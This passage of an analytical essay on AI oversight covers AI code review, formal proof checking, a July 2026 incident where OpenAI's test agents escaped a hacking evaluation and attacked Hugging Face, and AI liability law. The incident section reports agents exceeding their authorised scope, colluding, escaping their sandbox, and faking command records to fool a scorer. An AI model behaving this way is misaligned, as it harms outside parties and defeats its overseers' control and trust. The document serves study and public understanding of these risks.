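of what it was. A review that used to take 30 minutes would have to take about 14. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so for changes of that size, the time per line would fall from 51 seconds to 14.

In fact the company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were contributing, while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle. The company coped mainly by giving reviews to AI. Applying the percentages that He and colleagues report to every 100 pull requests before the goal gives roughly these numbers:

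| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. So for many changes, one AI system wrote the code, another reviewed it and no person commented. Some people may have read a simple change carefully and approved it without comment, but the study can't distinguish these approvals from those where somebody just clicked a button.

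The effect on quality is unclear. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps the missing human reviews had seldom caught anything important. But He and colleagues warn that their measures can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also estimate that AI adoption raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5 and that changes across the company account for the rest of the doubling, but reviewers had to handle the whole increase.

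This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and it was not an AI laboratory, but the pressure on reviewers seems to be common. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for code written by people.

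### Proofs that a simple program can check

Mathematics offers a way to check a machine's work without understanding it. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which names the rule that permits it. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one could write:

1. a = 2m, because a is even
2. b = 2n, because b is even
3. a + b = 2m + 2n, by substituting lines 1 and 2
4. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by the distributive law
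5. a + b = 2(m + n), from lines 3 and 4, so a + b is even

A proof checker compares each line with the rule it names and the earlier lines it uses. This comparison does not depend on why anybody chose line 4 or what even numbers are useful for. A million-line proof needs a million comparisons of the same kind, and a mistake in line 600,000 is no harder to find than one in line 3. Checking time therefore depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to discover.

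Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, leaves the final check to a fairly small program called the kernel. The kernel rejects an invalid step whether a student or a neural network proposed it. People who use Lean still rely on one machine to check another, but the kernel is far simpler than the AI whose proofs it checks. Experts can read the kernel's code, and other programmers can write independent checkers and compare their results with the kernel's.

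Users can also leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", which tells the program to accept a step without proof. Anyone can search for these gaps. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files contained none when OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems in August 2026.

That October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People posed the problems and decided which results to publish, but the model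 seems to have done almost everything in between.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, leaving 719. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions. Readers still had to check the rest, and a first reading can miss errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company had been confident in one attempt that experts later judged wrong.

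### What a valid proof leaves open

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody is known to have proved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody translates it into Lean but defines a prime as a positive whole number divisible by 1 and itself, forgetting to add "and by no other". Every positive whole number then counts as prime. The formal statement is now easy to prove, because any even number n greater than 2 is 1 + (n − 1), and Lean's checker would correctly accept the proof.

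Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but not the proof, which is usually a much smaller job than reading everything. A mathematician who understands one page of definitions can rely on a thousand pages of argument that no one has read. In newer fields the definitions are longer and easier to get wrong, and a machine may have written them too. But people can test them on simple cases. Checking whether 9 is prime under the faulty definition would reveal the mistake.

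The kernel also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or worth having. Scientific American reports that a result from OpenAI's Astra model was less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the later paper still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Mathematicians have to know the literature and compare arguments to decide how much credit the result deserves, and they may disagree.

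Formal proof does not settle who is responsible for a result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the company's model with the arguments, but OpenAI accepts responsibility for their correctness. That promise is easy to make in mathematics, where an error mostly wastes other people's time, and it is fairly easy to hold OpenAI to it.

Laboratories cannot extend this kind of checking to most of their other research. Programmers can prove that software meets an exact specification, such as never paying the same invoice twice. But nobody can yet write an exact specification of an AI system that is safe to release, or of an experiment that answers an interesting question. Kirgis and colleagues' agents followed the rules of honest research fairly well, reporting their failures and making their results reproducible. However, the experiments in their papers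 did not answer the question, and proof checkers do not test for that.

Even in mathematics, faster proofs leave people with more to evaluate. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish its results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group did not endorse the findings and that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Prompts were among the details the group had urged AI companies to disclose, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group called the release the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops where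 they can do so.

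## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: agents that acted outside their task

AI companies test a model for dangerous skills by giving it tasks that require them and scoring the results automatically. In July 2026, OpenAI ran such a test of hacking skills, and hundreds of the AI agents taking it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to do this and did not learn of it until a week after the attack ended.

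### A test with impossible questions

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledges that no model has solved 198 of the tasks. In at least some of them, the flaw cannot be used as the task requires, although the test's creators did not intend this.

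OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. It ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, to see what the models could do without them. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

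The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the reasoning the models write before acting, which is the evidence for what an agent "believed" or "wanted".

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas in a software store that all the agents shared. Others found it, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

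The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. That would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI was not using.

### The attack and its apparent motive

The agents reached the internet through flaws in the shared software store, then entered Hugging Face using login credentials they had found online and flaws in its data-processing system. On 11 and 12 July, in under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Hugging Face later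 said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled about 60 per cent as primarily interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as primarily interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Hugging Face's investigators thought the attackers were looking for test materials and solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions.

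METR based its conclusion on far more of the agents' reasoning than was available to Hugging Face. However, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and that model had taken part in the attack. METR also did not have time to check the classifications of motive carefully. According to all three accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on the test and had no grievance against Hugging Face.

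### How late the correction came

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the software store; around this time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it does not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the store, and take it offline |
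| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and begins containment |
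| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI's correction came nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and 23 days after the June alert. This was too late to prevent the damage, a danger Wiener had warned of in 1960. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

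Hugging Face, the victim, responded faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to a model they could run themselves and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

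But the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut it off. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped at about the same time. METR does not know why. If they had not stopped, the attack might have gone much further. Losing access to Hugging Face did not stop the agents' activity elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's software store using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

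Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled the message board. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down, but they found and stopped one more version on 29 July. For most of the incident, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know that it should. The June decision is harder to excuse, because staff had linked the suspicious activity to a particular test and still let it run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

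OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. An episode on 20 September gave some indication of how well the new arrangements worked. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that an agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. That would be a great improvement on July, but two hours is still a long time if agents can take over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

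OpenAI also paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After the September episode, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause covering training, evaluation and other tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. These pauses show that the company could stop work temporarily, at least after a public embarrassment.

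Similar problems occurred elsewhere and continued at OpenAI. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

### A badly configured tool

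Jerry Kaplan thinks that in the July incident people gave a tool a goal, set it up badly and got a bad result. On this view, OpenAI gave the agents the aim of passing the test, and breaking into Hugging Face was a means to it. Samuel similarly held that a machine's apparent intentions derive from its programmer's. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* calls Hugging Face a "shortcut" and the attack a case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking is more likely when a task is impossible, only the final answer counts and the score ignores harm to others. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

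The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Missing safeguards also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. If this result holds up, much of the behaviour depended on choices that OpenAI's staff made and could change.

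On this reading OpenAI also did what the owner of a dangerous tool should do, since it traced the cause, stopped the model and published an account. But Hugging Face found the attack first, and OpenAI may not have told the public everything. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that it had admitted to more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing but disclosed only 27. These were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety.

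### Agents, whoever set the goal

The other reading is based on how the agents pursued their goal. They had explicit instructions about permitted methods and often recognised that they were breaking them. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

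The agents also organised themselves. One sent hundreds of work assignments, about a tenth of all those posted on the board while it was active. Others developed rules for asking other agents to wait and for vetoing plans, and began signing messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first accepted the veto. A few agents limited their actions on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to join the attack. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

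Some of this cooperation is hard to explain as agents trying to raise their own scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing but would give the others information. One still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the group's benefit. It eventually agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational." It had already seen an improperly obtained flag and thought this had probably spoiled its own chances, so it gave up less than its remaining budget suggests. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and thinks this training spread to situations where it had not authorised collaboration.

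The agents also tried to fool the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of commands, mostly small trials of a method that agents hoped would deceive it. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people at OpenAI, although it could not rule out better-hidden attempts. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter on the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful.

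That explanation fits many of the facts, but it does not make the agents mere tools. They were agents in the engineers' sense. OpenAI had set their goal and was responsible for what they did, but it had no effective control over them from 11 to 13 July. The two readings differ more over what to expect in future. If the cause was a bad set-up, better tests and ordinary security should largely solve the problem, but if training produced a general tendency to ignore limits, the same behaviour should return whenever a capable system meets a new obstacle.

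### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI agents to act outside their tasks again. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to their book about the dangers of superhuman AI, they argue that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Engineers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and this also rewards any cheating they don't notice. A company therefore can't make a model obedient just by specifying obedience. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training for harder tasks tends to make models more driven, and that companies want this because customers want agents. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tests and, according to users, hid the cheating.

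For example, suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at a task that cannot be done honestly. In 95 it tries honestly and fails, and in five it cheats, twice without being detected. Only the two undetected cheating attempts are rewarded, so training makes cheating more likely, whatever the instructions say. If the task were possible and 40 of the honest attempts succeeded, 42 per cent of honest attempts (40 in 95) and 40 per cent of cheating attempts (two in five) would be rewarded, so training would slightly favour honesty.

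OpenAI found something similar in its own training records. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents probed beyond their permitted limits more often over time. OpenAI also concedes that the limits are hard to define, because people often want an agent to find shortcuts.

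A defender of the tool claim can accept all this but deny that control requires a complete specification. People breed sheepdogs without designing their brains, and control them through selection, training and fences. Developers can likewise remove impossible tasks, penalise cheating they discover, test the resulting model and restrict what it can access. The hundredfold reduction in OpenAI's experiments suggests that such measures can have a large effect even on a model that has already learned bad habits.

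This is a good reply to the claim that developers are helpless, but it only means disobedience will be rarer. If participation had fallen a hundredfold, seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. The number might have been zero, since the agents relied on each other's discoveries, but even one capable agent can do serious damage. Instructions don't always help this much. Infosecurity Magazine cites earlier METR research in which telling a model not to cheat had a negligible effect. OpenAI changed the surrounding software as well as the instructions, which may explain the difference.

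### Evidence that would separate the readings

The incidents in May are some evidence that ExploitGym was not the only cause. Agents tried to get round their limits while filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database, tasks unrelated to hacking. But they could not reach the files they needed, so these tasks were effectively impossible too. A better test would give the same model very hard but possible tasks in a sealed copy of the original environment. If the model stayed within its limits, the impossible tasks were probably the main cause. If it still broke out, repairing ExploitGym would not be enough.

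Researchers could also give agents an easy way to report that a task is impossible, and full marks for a correct report. In the July transcripts, some agents considered reporting misconduct but saw no way to do it. If agents used a reporting route when they had one, bad test design would explain much of the July agents' silence. That explanation would be weaker if they still preferred to ask each other.

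The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists further questions: whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. OpenAI has published some evidence on training, but METR's inquiry covered none of these questions. OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgements in drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

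Even under wider terms, METR could not have run new experiments on the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but while it lasts, nobody can test how the model would behave under a better set-up.

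## Patent, liability and oversight law: AI as a tool by rule

Legislators and judges can settle who owns what a machine produces, and who pays for the damage it causes, without first deciding whether the machine is an agent. For example, a court could make OpenAI pay for the damage from the attack on Hugging Face, even though nobody at the company decided to attack it. Legislators and judges can therefore treat a system as a tool however capable it is, and US patent law is the clearest example.

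### Only a person can be an inventor

In July 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on a signalling light and a container. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the sole inventor of both, and said he had contributed nothing to their conception. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told him to name a human inventor, and he went to court.

Thaler lost his appeal in the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The judges wrote that they did not need to ponder "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention, because Congress had already defined an inventor as an "individual". In American statutes that word ordinarily means a human being, and the Patent Act refers to that individual as "himself or herself", not "itself". For the purposes of the case, the USPTO did not dispute Thaler's account of what his AI system, DABUS, had done. The ruling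 therefore doesn't depend on how much the machine contributed, and Thaler would have lost even if it had been more capable.

The judges left open how the law treats inventions people make with AI's help. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (28 November 2025) applies the same test to these inventions as to any other. The inventor is whoever formed "a definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. The idea must be a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan", and clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. The inventor must also be able to describe the invention in detail.

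Under this guidance, AI systems are "instruments used by human inventors", comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. The USPTO counts them as tools of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention" even when they supply ideas. This wording presupposes that a human conceived the invention.

The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that had borrowed the courts' test for joint inventorship, which depends, among other things, on whether each person's contribution was significant. The USPTO now reasons that an AI system is not a person, so one human working with AI has no joint inventor. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to read those decisions more flexibly and to favour granting patents.

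### A chemist and a compound

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in gout. The system designs thousands of candidates, has a robotic laboratory make and test the best 40, and reports that compound 17 works. While reading the test data, the chemist notices that compound 17 also blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need, and realises that it might treat malaria. The system had recorded the measurement but drawn no conclusion from it.

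She has a good claim to be the inventor of the malaria treatment. She formed the idea of giving compound 17 to malaria patients, and patent law has long let inventors build on information from others. She may not even need to have shown that the treatment works. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), from which the USPTO takes much of its definition of conception, the Federal Circuit held that a drug company's scientists had conceived of using AZT against HIV before government scientists tested it.

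Her claim to the compound itself is much weaker. She set the goal of blocking an enzyme, and the system found the molecule. If a human colleague had designed compound 17, he would be the inventor, and she could not become one by reading his notes. But she has now read the report and has a complete idea of the molecule in her mind. A lenient examiner might accept that as conception, since no other person has a better claim.

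The guidance doesn't settle the point for compounds. For plants, the USPTO requires the inventor to have contributed to creating the new variety, so appreciating what is unique about it and reproducing it is not enough. A court that applied the same standard to chemistry would find that compound 17 has no inventor, but the plant rule comes from a separate part of the statute. The likely results are:

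| What the chemist does | Who is the inventor? |
|---|---|
| Asks for an enzyme blocker and reads the report | Probably nobody, for the compound |
| Realises that the compound could treat malaria | The chemist, for that use |
| Works out how to alter the compound to make it less toxic | The chemist, for the altered compound |
| Specifies the molecule herself and has the system test it | The chemist, for the compound |

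If no person conceived the compound, nobody can validly patent it in the United States. The company could try to keep it secret, but competitors can analyse a medicine once it is on sale. Thaler argued that AI inventions should be patentable to encourage innovation. The judges called this speculative and said they had to follow the statute's text in any case.

The company could also name the chemist as the inventor. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so an examiner may never ask how she got the molecule. But a competitor accused of copying it would look into that, and could try to have the patent declared invalid. Thaler's applications failed at once because he said openly that the machine had made the inventions.

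Patent law therefore gives no credit for setting goals, the part of the work that those who call AI a tool most expect people to keep. Someone who sets a goal and leaves the solution to the machine is using a tool in the ordinary sense, but is not an inventor. If AI systems outperformed people at designing things, this rule could leave companies with very few inventors, even though their tools were excellent.

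### Authors

Thaler also applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner. The D.C. Circuit again decided the matter by reading the statute in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Under the Copyright Act, copyright usually lasts the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow or children, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The judges thought these provisions made no sense for a machine. They also found that wherever the Act mentions machines, the context shows they are "tools, not authors".

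The judges supported this reading with a 1978 report from a commission set up by Congress. The report called the computer "an inert instrument" that can do only what a person directs it to, which is close to Samuel's answer to Wiener. That describes current systems poorly, but the judges used it only as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976. They acknowledged that people might one day build machines comparable to human beings, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, and left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

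People can still copyright work they make with AI, but it is unclear how much they must contribute. The Copyright Office refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, even though the application named a human author. Thaler's case did not clarify this. He argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, much as a photographer is the author of a photograph, but he raised this too late for the judges to consider.

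On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, so the D.C. Circuit's decision stands. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that the Court can still consider human authorship in a later case.

### Liability in California

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant sued for harm from AI that they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A bill, AB 316, added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

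Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent run a building's heating and tells it to save money. The agent turns the heating off on a freezing night, and burst pipes ruin a tenant's belongings. Under AB 316, the landlord cannot defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But he can argue that the pipes were faulty and would have burst anyway, that he could not have foreseen what happened, or that the developer was partly to blame. The tenant may still have to prove that the landlord was careless, because AB 316 does not create the strict liability that Aguirre wants.

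Defendants could bring back much of what the law excludes by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. The landlord might say that nobody could have predicted this particular decision, and the tenant might answer that anyone could have predicted some foolish decision from an agent told to cut costs. The effect of AB 316 will depend heavily on how precisely courts expect defendants to have foreseen the danger. For example, OpenAI could not use its agents' autonomy as a defence in a Californian lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. It could claim that the attack was unforeseeable, but its staff had already seen agents reach the internet in May.

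AB 316 was mostly preventive. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for state senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, reported no examples of defendants who had successfully used the autonomy defence. It described a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees.

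Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how the AI had behaved. The Senate's last amendments, in September 2025, clarified that defendants could still present evidence about other causes and other people's fault.

The Senate analysis summed up the principle as holding people responsible for harm "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". The statute itself defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which allows for highly autonomous systems, and never calls AI a tool. A Californian court can therefore hold a company liable for harm caused by an AI agent while accepting that it is an agent.

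### The overseer in European law

The European Union's AI Act is meant to put a capable person in charge before any harm occurs. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Take an employee who oversees a bank's system for scoring loan applications. *Article 14* requires the system to come to the bank in a form that enables her, as far as is appropriate, to:

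- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong, for instance by misjudging self-employed applicants
- remain aware of automation bias in her own decisions
- interpret its scores correctly, so that she does not mistake a score of 70 for a 70 per cent chance of repayment
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse a particular result
- stop it with a button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state

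The bank has duties as well. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) requires whoever deploys the system to give overseers competence, training, authority and support. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Laws on policing, migration, border control or asylum can waive this requirement where they treat it as disproportionate.

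These are sensible conditions for effective control, and they do not require the employee to approve every loan or follow every calculation. She can learn from test results that the system misjudges self-employed applicants without knowing why it does. But Article 14 regulates her ability to intervene, and the medical trials suggest that many interventions make results worse. She may also know about automation bias and still fail to resist it, and a bank could satisfy the letter of the awareness requirement with an hour of training.

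*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a proposal by Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms. Green would move the burden of oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to justify using a system and evaluate it, and the public or its representatives would then review and approve the decision. Such an evaluation exposed the flaws of the Epic Sepsis Model. But it would not help the loan applicant whose unusual circumstances only a person looking at the file would notice, so Green's proposal seems better as an addition to Article 14 than as a replacement.

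As of late 2026, companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the one that scores loans, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

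### The responsibility gap

These laws make people answer for machines whose behaviour they may be unable to predict. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this would often be unjust. In his view, we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing enough about how it will behave. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can predict how its behaviour will change, so neither has the necessary control. The machine cannot bear responsibility either. Matthias did not think society would realistically give up such machines, so it would have to face cases in which nobody was responsible.

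Matthias's argument depends on how specifically people must be able to predict a harm to be responsible for it. A tiger's owner cannot know whom it will bite or when, but can foresee that it might bite somebody, so we blame an owner who leaves the cage open. Samuel could not predict the weights his checkers program would learn, but he knew they might be bad. A responsibility gap exists only when nobody could reasonably have anticipated even the kind of harm that occurred. Such cases are probably rarer than Matthias feared, though they may become more common as systems take on work that nobody has automated before.

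Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to describe the control that would prevent such gaps. Their paper "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018) grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing, neither of which requires a person to approve each action.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a firm runs driverless delivery vans and wants parcels to arrive on time, but not if that means hurting anyone. One afternoon a school closes early and children fill the street. A van that slows down is tracking the firm's reasons, even if nobody at the firm knows about the children. It would fail the condition if it kept driving at the speed limit because its instructions don't mention children, even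 if it followed every instruction and a supervisor had a stop button.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The standard example is a drunk driver who can no longer control the car when it crashes. We blame him because we can trace the crash back to his earlier decision to drink before driving. In the same way, if a supervisor knows that the vans' cameras fail in low sun and sends a van out at dusk, we can trace an accident back to her. Tracing fails if no one person both knows about the fault and decides when the vans run. For example, the engineers might know about it but have no say in the schedule, while the supervisor sets the schedule without knowing about it. The firm may still have to pay for an accident.

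A case can meet the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, as the July 2026 incident did. OpenAI's agents failed the tracking condition because many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. The tracing condition is easier to meet, since people at OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of the shared software store, and the company restarted hacking tests two days later.

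The European rules come fairly close to requiring tracing, since the overseer must have competence and authority as well as a formal right to intervene. AB 316 requires neither condition and applies equally to a firm that understood its system and one that never examined it.

### Who should pay, and who should take the blame

The best argument for these liability rules is that they hold responsible someone who can reduce the danger. A company that sells or uses an AI system can test it, limit its access, insure against accidents and withdraw it. The system has no money and no reputation to protect, so letting companies blame it would leave victims without compensation and give companies a reason to use systems they don't understand.

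The law also commonly makes people pay for the acts of somebody they could not fully control. Employers generally have to compensate people whom their employees carelessly injure at work, even if the employer chose and trained the employee well. Nobody thinks this makes the employee a tool. The employer profits from the work and can spread the cost, which is enough to justify the payment even if the employer is not to blame. This answers a good part of Matthias' worry.

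The same reasoning is much less convincing when the person held responsible has few resources or little choice. AB 316 covers anyone who "used" AI, so it covers a café owner whose booking chatbot starts giving false information about allergens after the developer changes the model. She could not inspect or refuse the change. She can try to prove that the developer was at fault, but the developer holds most of the evidence, and she may have to pay lawyers even if she wins.

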